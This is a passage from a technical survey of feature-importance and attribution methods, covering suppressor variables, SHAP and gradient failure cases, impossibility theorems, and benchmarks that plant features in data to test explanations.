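Paillard and colleagues tested both approaches with neural networks and random forests on three standard simulated problems with 20 features each. Scoring the combined model gave smaller errors for LOCO and SAGE and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. It made little difference for CFI or permutation importance, because these measures subtract two losses of the same model, which cancels most of the model's excess loss.

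They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people, using boosted trees. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Its LOCO scores identified two proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, that earlier research had linked to insulin and body fat. When they averaged the single models' scores instead, the error bars largely overlapped zero.

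### Suppressor variables

All of this takes for granted that a strongly relevant feature deserves credit. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, dispute that. Their example is a signal z hidden by interference h:

x1 = z + h, x2 = h, y = z,

where z and h are independent. The first feature is a contaminated measurement of the target and the second measures only the contamination. The model x1 − x2 recovers y perfectly, but x2 is independent of y. Such a feature is a suppressor variable.

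Let z and h each be −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then x1 is −2, 0 or 2, and in the half of cases where it is 0 it gives no information about y. The scores in bits are:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about y on its own | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE, and MDI at K = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| MDI at K = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LOCO | 1.00 | 0.50 |

x2 is strongly relevant by definition, so the guarantee requires its score to be positive. At K = 2, an idealised forest even scores x2 as high as x1, because every tree splits on x1 first and leaves half the uncertainty for x2 to resolve.

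Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of many methods for a version with normally distributed interference. Permutation importance and the weights of the best linear model both give the suppressor a nonzero score, and its weight can be more than twice that of x1. Several popular methods for explaining single predictions also give it a nonzero score. Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, is among the methods that give it zero. In the example above, the output is z, so the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

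Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn the objection into a requirement called the statistical association property. Under this property, a method should give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is associated with the target on its own. They argue that people otherwise draw false conclusions. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age affects disease risk, or may reject a sound model because age should be irrelevant. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model may mean that the model is removing the influence of sex from another feature.

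The usual reply is that the best predictions need x2, since accuracy in the example falls from 100% to 75% without it. Haufe and colleagues accept that removing or altering x2 makes predictions worse, but they take this as evidence against judging explanations by loss of accuracy. For someone deciding which measurements to keep, though, loss of accuracy is what matters, and a score of zero for x2 would lead to the wrong decision.

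The association property also has a serious drawback when features interact. Neither member of an XOR pair is associated with the target Y on its own, so the property requires a score of zero for both, even though together they determine Y. Haufe and colleagues mention discovering unknown genetic interactions as one purpose of explanations, but a method with this property would assign zero to every gene in a pure interaction. Wilming and colleagues leave interacting features to future work.

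No score calculated from the data alone can credit XOR features and reject suppressors in every case, because the two can have identical distributions. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and Y is computed as X1 XOR X2. Alternatively, suppose Y and X2 are independent fair bits, and X2 contaminates a measurement of Y to give X1 = Y XOR X2. Both processes produce the same four combinations of values with the same probabilities. Changing X2 changes Y in the first process, but affects only the measurement X1 in the second, where X2 is a suppressor. Telling the two processes apart requires an experiment or knowledge of how the data arose.

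## Why gradients and Shapley explanations of single predictions lack the guarantee

Global measures such as SAGE compare losses over a whole dataset. Many analysts instead explain a network's predictions one at a time, then average the absolute scores to rank the features. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) cites ten scientific studies that do this with SHAP, the most popular method. The usual versions of these methods can give a strongly relevant feature a score of zero on every row of the data, even if the network predicts perfectly.

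### Three scores for one prediction

The input gradient ∂f/∂x_j at the row x being explained measures how fast the output of the model f changes when x_j changes slightly and the other features stay the same.

Integrated gradients average this slope along a straight line from a baseline b, often a row of zeros, to x:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j(b + α(x − b)) dα.

SHAP applies Shapley values to a single prediction, and TreeSHAP computes them for trees. The value of a set S of features is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input x, and the score φ_j(x) is the Shapley value of feature j computed from these set values. The usual form, interventional SHAP, draws the features outside S from the data without regard to those in S, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given those in S. The two agree when the features are independent.

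Unlike gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP are complete, which means that the scores for a row add up to the model's output for that row minus a reference output. The reference is the output at the baseline for integrated gradients and the average output for SHAP.

A gradient can be zero at a row where the feature matters a lot. For example, the output of the small network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give x a score of 1, because the path from 0 to 2 crosses the sloping part. Smooth units behave similarly, and a sigmoid unit with an input of 10 has a slope of about 0.00005.

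### Exclusive-or, one row at a time

Integrated gradients fix the saturated unit but can fail on an interaction. The function

f = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

equals X1 XOR X2 when both features are bits. Its slope in x1 is 1 − 2·x2. With the baseline (0,0), the slope at the point α of the way to x is 1 − 2α·x2, and integrating gives IG_1 = x1(1 − x2). By symmetry, IG_2 = x2(1 − x1).

At the input (1,1), X1 and X2 both score zero, even though changing either bit alone would change the output from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to ½ over the first half of the line and falls back to 0 over the second, so the positive and negative slopes cancel. The table gives the scores for X1 and X2, in that order, at all four inputs. The SHAP column assumes fair, independent bits.

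| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Average absolute score | | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Any complete method that uses this baseline and treats the two features alike also gives both a score of zero at (1,1), because the scores must be equal and add up to f(1,1) − f(0,0) = 0.

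The zeros depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (½,½), integrated gradients give exactly the scores in the SHAP column. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method depends on choices of this kind, and that researchers should report these choices alongside the scores.

Averaging the absolute scores over the four inputs gives both features positive values under all three methods, but averaging over the rows of the data does not always restore the guarantee.

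### Perfect networks with zero scores on every row

Each of the following networks predicts its target perfectly, and each gives a strongly relevant feature a score of zero on every row.

For gradients, suppose x is always 0 or 2, and the target is 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 2. The network ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(x − 3/2) outputs 0 for every x up to ½ and 1 for every x from 3/2 up. It is flat at both values of x that occur, so its gradient with respect to x is zero on every row.

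For integrated gradients, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let Y be 1 only if both are 1. The network

f = x2 − ReLU(x2 − 2·x1)

computes Y exactly. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the ReLU unit is off and the output equals x2, so X1 gets no credit. X1 also scores zero at the other three inputs. X2 scores 1 at (1,1) and takes all the credit, even though Y depends on the two features in the same way.

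For interventional SHAP, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let X3 be an exact copy of X2, and let Y equal X1. Suppose the network outputs X1 when X2 and X3 agree and −5·X1 when they differ. They never differ in the data, so the network is always right. To calculate the scores, however, SHAP combines values of X2 and X3 from different rows. For a row with X1 = 1, the score of X1 comes from these changes:

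| Features already known | Expected output before | After revealing X1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| X2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1/6 |
| X3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1/6 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to zero. The same happens when X1 = 0, so X1, the one feature that determines Y, has a SHAP score of zero in both cases. The irrelevant features X2 and X3 each score 0.25 or −0.25.

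Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly −5, but the data don't constrain the network where X2 and X3 differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a similar counterexample with two continuous features whose values lie on a ring. They also note that Slack and colleagues used this lack of constraint in 2020 to make an unfair model look fair.

### What averaging over more inputs restores

The gradient example fails because the network changes only between the values that occur in the data. If the average covers the region in between, a guarantee does hold. Suppose that f is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, as is true of every ReLU network. Suppose also that the inputs have a positive density throughout a box, with a range for each feature. Then the mean absolute gradient of a feature is zero exactly when f ignores that feature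 within the box:

1. If f ignores x_j, its slope in x_j is zero everywhere, and so is the average.
2. Conversely, a Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point. If the mean absolute gradient in x_j is zero, the slope is zero at almost every point.
3. Fix the other features and move x_j across its range. On almost every such line, the slope is zero almost everywhere.
4. The change in a Lipschitz function along a line is the integral of its slope, so f is constant on these lines. By continuity, it is constant on all the others too.

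A small mean absolute gradient is also informative if the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. When one feature varies and the others stay fixed, the gap between the highest and lowest output is at most the integral of the absolute slope. A mean absolute gradient of 0.01 therefore implies that moving the feature across its whole range changes the output by at most 0.01 on average.

The Lipschitz condition excludes decision trees. A tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so every feature has a mean absolute gradient of zero, no matter how heavily the tree relies on it.

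Integrated gradients have the same property if the box contains the baseline. If a feature scores zero throughout the box, the model's slope with respect to that feature integrates to zero from the baseline to every point in the box along each ray. The slope must therefore be zero almost everywhere on each ray within the box, and hence almost everywhere in the box.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's interventional SHAP score is zero at every combination of individually possible feature values if and only if the model ignores that feature on those combinations. When the features are independent, all these combinations already occur in the data, which is why SHAP's average for XOR had to be positive.

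In their proof, the score is A − B, where A is a weighted average of the expected outputs with feature j known, and B is the same average with j unknown. B never depends on x_j, so if the score is zero everywhere, A does not depend on x_j either. The step from f to A is linear and reversible, and it turns functions that do not depend on x_j into functions that also do not depend on it. With finitely many combinations of feature values, only such functions can produce an A that does not depend on x_j, so f does not depend on x_j.

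The practical remedy is to shuffle each column of the table independently and run SHAP on the shuffled rows. In the example with the copied bit, this raises the average absolute score of X1 from 0 to 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for models with d features and outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled data is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. Since always predicting ½ gives an error of at most 0.25, the bound is useful with 100 features only for scores below 0.000025. The error is also measured on shuffled rows, many of which may never occur in reality.

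Conditional SHAP does not need shuffling, because it uses only the model's outputs on possible rows. In the copied-bit example it gives X1 a score of 0.5 or −0.5 and the other features zero. A short calculation shows that this is no accident. Multiply a feature's conditional SHAP score on each row by the model's output and average over the rows. The result is a weighted sum of the output variance that the feature explains when added to each set of other features. No term is negative, and the set of all other features has weight 1/p. For outputs between 0 and 1, therefore,

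average |φ_j| ≥ E[Var(f | others)]/p.

If f still varies with a feature when the others are known, the average is positive. The conditional distributions are difficult to estimate, so most software uses the interventional version.

### From reliance to relevance

The target appears in none of the formulas for these averages, so the guarantees concern the model's reliance on a feature. If a network for the noisy-parity example outputs X3, the strongly relevant X1 and X2 have gradients, integrated gradients and interventional SHAP scores of zero everywhere. These zeros are correct because the network uses neither feature. Conversely, a linear model containing 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2 has a mean absolute gradient of 0.36 for X1 even if X1 is unrelated to the target.

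The bound on CFI implies that a network must use X if it is accurate enough, meaning that its excess cross-entropy is smaller than the information that only X supplies. If the network is also Lipschitz and the inputs fill a box, the mean absolute gradient with respect to X is positive.

This is the closest counterpart to the theorem on forests. It covers every strongly relevant feature of a sufficiently accurate network, however it was trained. Like the theorem, it sets no minimum size for the score, and it applies only to the average.

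### Models in which the deciding feature scores zero

The strongest criticism of using SHAP to explain single predictions comes from Joao Marques-Silva and co-workers, who define relevance through logic. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one with no smaller sufficient subset.

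One of their models has two binary features. It outputs 1 whenever X1 = 1. When X1 = 0, it outputs 1.5 if X2 = 1 and −0.5 if X2 = 0. At the input (1,1), X1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so X1 is relevant in their sense and X2 is not. But with all four inputs equally likely, X1 gets a SHAP score of 0 and X2 gets 0.25. SHAP averages a feature's effect over both orders of revealing the features. Revealing X1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after X2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

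*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an early statement of the criticism, explains the cause. Once the known features guarantee the prediction, revealing another changes nothing. A SHAP score therefore comes only from sets of known features that leave the prediction open, and across those sets a feature's effects can have opposite signs and cancel. The problem also occurs outside small tables of discrete values. Létoffé and colleagues describe a Lipschitz model with two continuous features in which the deciding feature scores zero.

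Unlike strong relevance, which concerns the data, their notion of relevance concerns a model and applies to one input at a time. If the target equals the output of the two-feature model, both X1 and X2 are strongly relevant, although X2 is irrelevant in their sense at (1,1). The definitions agree when all inputs are considered together. If changing a feature alone would change the output at some input, every sufficient set at that input must contain the feature. A feature is therefore relevant in their sense at one or more inputs exactly when the model uses it.

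The counterexample does not show that SHAP can miss a strongly relevant feature altogether, because X1 has a score of 0.5 or −0.5 at the two inputs where X2 = 0, and its average absolute score is 0.25. Similarly, a feature's local MDI can be zero for one row while its average over all rows is positive. But a person who receives an explanation of only one decision, such as a refused loan, does not see the average.

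A different definition of explanation might change the verdict on Shapley scores. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers one alternative, which counts only the sufficient sets with the fewest features instead of all minimal ones. This change never makes an irrelevant feature relevant, so irrelevant features with nonzero scores remain a problem. The result does not settle whether sufficiency is the right standard. SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and in the two-feature model X1 has opposing effects on that difference. Its score of zero is correct by that measure but misleading as a guide to what would change the output.

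The critics want to keep Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a value to each set of features, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces the definition of Shapley values. In the corrected version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set has value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant in their sense. At (1,1) in the two-feature model, X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0. For XOR, each feature scores ½ at every input, including those where integrated gradients gave both zero.

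This repair requires checking sufficiency, which is computationally hard for complex models. The program nuSHAP therefore checks it only against a sample of rows, and a set that looks sufficient in the sample may not be. The corrected score also ignores how much the output changes. For a numerical output, the analyst must choose a tolerance below which changes do not count, and with a tolerance of zero, a feature with a tiny effect can be as relevant as any other.

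Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris dataset, about 0.7 on another, and close to zero on images of handwritten digits. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation. The comparison shows that the choice of definition affects the ranking, but not which ranking is more useful.

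### When a score does not reveal local behaviour

Other uses of these scores depend on the direction of an effect. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

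The theorem covers any two ways the output might depend on a feature near x, such as rising and falling. A user must decide which one is present from the feature's score alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates in the two cases, each taken for the model of that kind on which the user does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The researchers assume that the feature is continuous, that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of x, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

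The proof constructs a model that depends on only one feature:

1. Choose any behaviour near x and any score.
2. Let f depend on x_j alone, with the chosen behaviour near x. By linearity and completeness, the other features score zero and x_j scores f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
3. Change f outside the neighbourhood until that average gives the chosen score. The behaviour near x stays the same.

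Any SHAP score can therefore occur with any local behaviour of the model. For example, if a feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, its SHAP score at x = 0 is zero for the models f = x, f = −x and f = 0, although the first increases with x, the second decreases and the third is constant.

A worst case over all possible models might not matter for trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. They then used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close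 to chance on images.

The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients give the right answer for small enough changes, but the saturated unit shows how they fail for larger ones. The paper recommends changing the input and running the model again. In one of its examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with a probability above 90%, whether changing ten features by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. This calculation assumes a limit on the model's slope, and the test never gives a false positive.

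*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the features only near x and applies Shapley values to the variance of the output, so the model's behaviour far from x has little influence on the scores. However, for a smooth model and small perturbations, a feature's score is close to minus its squared gradient times the variance of its perturbation, so a saturated feature again scores close to zero.

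Two later papers describe the theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and a 2026 paper on correlated features presents it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues show that having both does not make the score at one input informative about the model near that input. This result is compatible with the guarantees for averages, and the theorem does not involve the data's target, so it does not settle whether scores can detect strongly relevant features over a whole dataset.

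### Rankings of correlated features

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ask whether a ranking of features would survive retraining. They consider three requirements. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, which is different from completeness in SHAP.

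Caraker and colleagues' theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the result in the proof language Lean.

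Correlation makes the proof's assumption plausible, though the proof does not use it. If two features play identical roles in the data and the training method treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank above the other, so retraining reverses their order half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

The paper's estimates of how unequal the scores become are less secure than its theorem. For boosted trees, it derives that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of its partner, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.26, but in the paper's XGBoost simulations the measured ratio of split counts was 1.99 for trees of depth 1 and 1.30 for trees of depth 3.

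The theorem concerns the order of the scores, so it does not rule out a guarantee that they are positive. For example, if Y is X1 + X2 plus noise and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, both are strongly relevant. Models fitted to different samples may rank the two differently, even if both have large scores in every model. The ranking of exact copies can also change between models, but neither copy is strongly relevant.

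Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP score over many separately trained models, and reporting a tie when the difference between two features remains unclear. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. They estimate that 2.71·σ²/Δ² models are enough to order the pair. That is 11 models when Δ is half of σ, and 271 when Δ is a tenth of σ. If two features have identical roles, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to order them.

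Averaging absolute scores can also give a high score to a feature whose effects cancel across models. If half of the models contain the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2 and the other half contain its negative, averaging the models' predictions cancels these terms, so the combined model does not use X1. The average absolute score of X1 is still as high as in any one of the models, while applying SHAP to the combined model gives X1 a score of zero.

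## Tests on neural networks with planted features

The last section described networks that predict perfectly even though a strongly relevant feature gets a score of zero. Their weights were chosen by hand, and ordinary training might never produce them. Testing attribution methods on trained networks requires knowing which features a network uses, and nobody knows this for networks trained on natural data. Several groups have therefore planted a feature in the data, designed the task so that a network can succeed only by using that feature, and checked whether the attribution method finds it.

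### Forcing a network to use a feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, start from a medical example. X-ray images come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre stamps a small timestamp on its images. A network trained to detect cancer might use the timestamp, but it might also use only the tissue, as a doctor would. Adding a timestamp to the cancer images therefore doesn't guarantee that a network uses it. Their procedure for two classes removes the alternative:

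1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).
2. Alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new images. If this is clearly above the limit, the network uses the alteration.
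4. Apply the attribution method, and measure the share of the total credit that falls inside the altered region.

With r = 0.5, the original image contains no information about the new label, and the watermark provides the full bit. With r = 0.9, the original image leaves at least 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that label, the same amount that only X1 can remove in the noisy-parity example. The altered region as a whole is therefore strongly relevant, but a single pixel in it may not be, because its neighbours can contain the same information.

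Step 3 rarely goes wrong by chance. On 200 test images with r = 0.5, a classifier that ignores the watermark has less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of reaching 95% accuracy. With r = 0.9 the chance is about 0.8%, and with r = 1 the test gives no assurance.

Zhou and colleagues define the altered region as every place where any class could have an alteration. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, so it is correct to credit that space.

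Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier experiment lacked such safeguards. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and treated only the background as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify accurately from the animal alone, the background alone or both. Cutting out the animal also leaves its outline in the background, so the two sources of information are hard to separate.

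A method that fails a planted test is unreliable for at least that kind of feature and network. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works on natural data, because planted features are usually easy cases, confined to a known region and almost perfectly predictive. Natural images contain many overlapping signals, which a network may combine in ways that no planted feature imitates. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run before analysing the real model, by planting a feature in their own data and testing the planned method on it.

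### Altered photographs

In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of objects into ten kinds of scenes to make 100,000 images. To vary how much a network depended on the objects, they trained one ResNet50, a standard image network, to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to chance but did not lower the second's, so the object's pixels should get more credit in the first. Among the methods that score pixels, GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, gave the largest difference in credit between the two networks.

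In a finer test, Yang and Kim pasted dogs into between one and ten of the scene types. Removing the dogs cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only those scenes contained dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when all ten scene types did. The importance GradCAM assigned to the dogs closely followed this decline. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, outlined the dogs almost as strongly even when removing them barely reduced accuracy.

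These tests check whether features get undeserved credit, so they don't measure how often the scores miss relevant features. Zhou and colleagues also point out that removing pasted pixels gives the network a kind of image it never saw in training. A drop in accuracy may therefore reflect the unfamiliar image as well as the loss of the feature.

Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of species with r = 0.5. They altered the positive images in one of five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe or adding a watermark. The network exceeded 95% accuracy in 70% of runs, and they examined five attribution methods on those networks.

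Nearly all the credit should have fallen inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, giving an average of 69% of the credit to regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have given those regions 40%. The methods often found a watermark's presence more easily than its absence, probably because the network responds to a watermark and predicts the negative class by default. LIME, which explains a prediction by hiding patches of the image, can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one.

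Making the alteration fainter had no consistent effect, except that SHAP gave higher scores to more visible watermarks. An analyst would want the reverse, because people overlook faint artefacts.

Zhou and colleagues also raised r, so that the original image became informative again. There is then no single correct share, but Shapley values calculated on accuracy set a minimum. Treat the altered region and the rest of the image as two players, and let p be the network's accuracy. The region's share must be at least

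(2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1),

which is about 1.5 − r for a nearly perfect network. With r = 0.8, the region should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's share fell as r rose when the alteration was a watermark, but for the other alterations no method showed the expected trend.

A region that gets 40% of the credit has not been missed, because its score is well above zero and the theorem on forests guarantees only a score above zero. The test also counts credit given to an irrelevant pixel as an error, even when the network relies on that pixel. For example, the pixel may raise the network's output for a class from 3 to 4 without changing the predicted class or the accuracy. A method that measures reliance is correct to give it some credit.

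Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that gradients can highlight uninformative parts of an image when the position of the informative part varies between images. Each of their images had two blocks, a handwritten digit that determined the label and a pattern that carried no information, and the digit could be in either position. In networks with ordinary training, the gradient for a single image highlighted both blocks. When they fixed the digit's position, the gradient highlighted only the digit. They proved that the same failure occurs in a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. The problem was much smaller in networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input.

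Both positions are relevant over the whole dataset because either can hold the digit. Gradients averaged over all the images can therefore correctly identify which pixels the network uses, even when the gradient for one image is misleading.

### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues applied the same design to 12,000 beer reviews. They labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Their network was an LSTM that read each review word by word in both directions and combined the results using attention weights, which many people treat as a measure of each word's importance. It classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles because the labels were random.

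The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review, and those in the other half were set at random to all "a" or all "the". When the informative half came second, its articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the random ones received about 12.6%.

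By these numbers, attention is a poor guide to the words that matter, but this may be because the LSTM's internal state at each word also reflects the words before and after it. The network can therefore identify which article the review contains while attending to a different word, so a low attention weight on the article doesn't mean the network is ignoring it.

The design of rationale models avoids this problem. One part selects some words, and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. To predict well, the model must normally select at least one informative article, although the selector could in principle encode the label in its choice of other words. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. In the simple task, both selected almost exactly the right words, except that one version often chose the opening words when allowed very few. In the harder task, the version trained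 by reinforcement learning left out some informative articles and selected uninformative ones instead.

In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used planted words to test attribution methods on LSTMs and on BERT, a pretrained language model. They report that some popular settings of these methods did badly even when a simple word decided the label. A method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well on BERT. They recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and in these tests it labeled texts instead of writing them, so the results may not carry over to current language models.

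### Simulated tables and images

With fully simulated data, a researcher knows the role of every feature. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated 20 features, ten of which affected a numerical target. They trained fully connected networks on samples of various sizes, selected the ten features with the largest absolute scores for each test row, and averaged the F1 score over 1,000 rows and 500 repetitions. Because they selected ten features and ten were relevant, F1 equals the share of relevant features found, and 1 − F1 is the miss rate, which would be one half on average for a random ranking.

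Plain gradients missed almost no features when the effects were linear or the features were categorical, even with small samples. For non-linear effects and large samples, methods that approximate Shapley values did better. Integrated gradients with a single baseline missed more features, and multiplying the gradient by the input worked poorly for non-linear effects.

The good result for gradients comes partly from ranking the features separately in each row. Suppose a network has a weight of 1 on X1 and a leftover weight of 0.05 on a useless feature, and the two features are independent and standard normal. The gradient ranks X1 first in every row. The SHAP scores are X1 and 0.05 times the useless feature, so X1 ranks second in about 3% of rows, those where it is close to its mean. Averaging the absolute scores over many rows would correct this.

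Gradients did badly when Koenen and Wright tested how well methods estimate each feature's contribution to a particular prediction. For continuous features, the correlation between gradients and the true contributions was around zero, while Shapley-based methods tracked strong effects closely. The best method therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to find the relevant features or measure their contributions to a prediction.

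These data contained no interactions or correlated features. Koenen and Wright did not check whether each network had learned each feature, so some of the misses with small samples may have occurred because the network had not learned the feature.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) included suppressors, which are features that are useful only in combination with others. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. Interference unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, so the upper right pixels were suppressors. Correlated noise affected every pixel. The two models, a logistic regression and a single-layer network, were linear, and both classified almost perfectly when the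 signal was strongest.

Wilming and colleagues measured the probability that a pixel with class signal scores higher than one without, which is 0.5 by chance. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP did moderately well, and methods based on the covariance between each pixel and the model's output came close to 1.

Credit for a suppressor counts as a mistake in these figures, in line with the position described in the section on global measures. The figures don't measure how often a method misses strongly relevant features. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to C⁻¹a, where a is the signal's effect on each pixel and C is the covariance of the pixels within a class. Because the noise covariance is random, all of these weights are nonzero with probability one. All 64 pixels are therefore strongly relevant, including those labeled unimportant in the benchmark.

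Some of the results recorded as errors are correct when judged by strong relevance. Gradients, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all assigned substantial importance to the upper right pixels, which, like the inputs to XOR, carry no information about the class on their own. Permutation importance and one of the propagation methods may have failed in the lower left corner, where the pixels contain signal without the interference. They assigned these pixels much less importance than the suppressors in the upper right.

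### One criterion for networks, forests and boosting

The experiments so far test only neural networks. The closest comparison across model families is in the current version of the paper by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, which applies the same global measures to boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector regression. They judge the results by their minimal axiom, under which only strongly relevant features should have nonzero scores.

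Their main simulation has 5,000 rows and ten normally distributed features, X0 to X9, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours. The target is

Y = X0 + 2·X1 − X4² + X7·X8.

The exact total Sobol indices, which CFI, LOCO and the surplus estimate up to a constant factor, are easy to work out for this model:

| Feature | Share of the variance of Y |
|---|---|
| X1 | 17.7% |
| X4 | 13.5% |
| X0 | 6.0% |
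| X7 and X8 (each) | 4.4% |
| The other five | 0 |

For both boosted trees and random forests, the measures that satisfy the axiom scored the irrelevant features near zero, while conditional SAGE and LOCI did not. Measures that share a target gave similar values whether they refitted the model, replaced the feature or averaged over it. The boosted trees predicted better than the forests, but their importance scores varied more between runs.

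The interaction in this simulation is not pure, because X7 and X8 have a correlation of 0.6. The mean of X7·X8 for a given X7 is therefore 0.6·X7², so a greedy tree can find X7 without X8.

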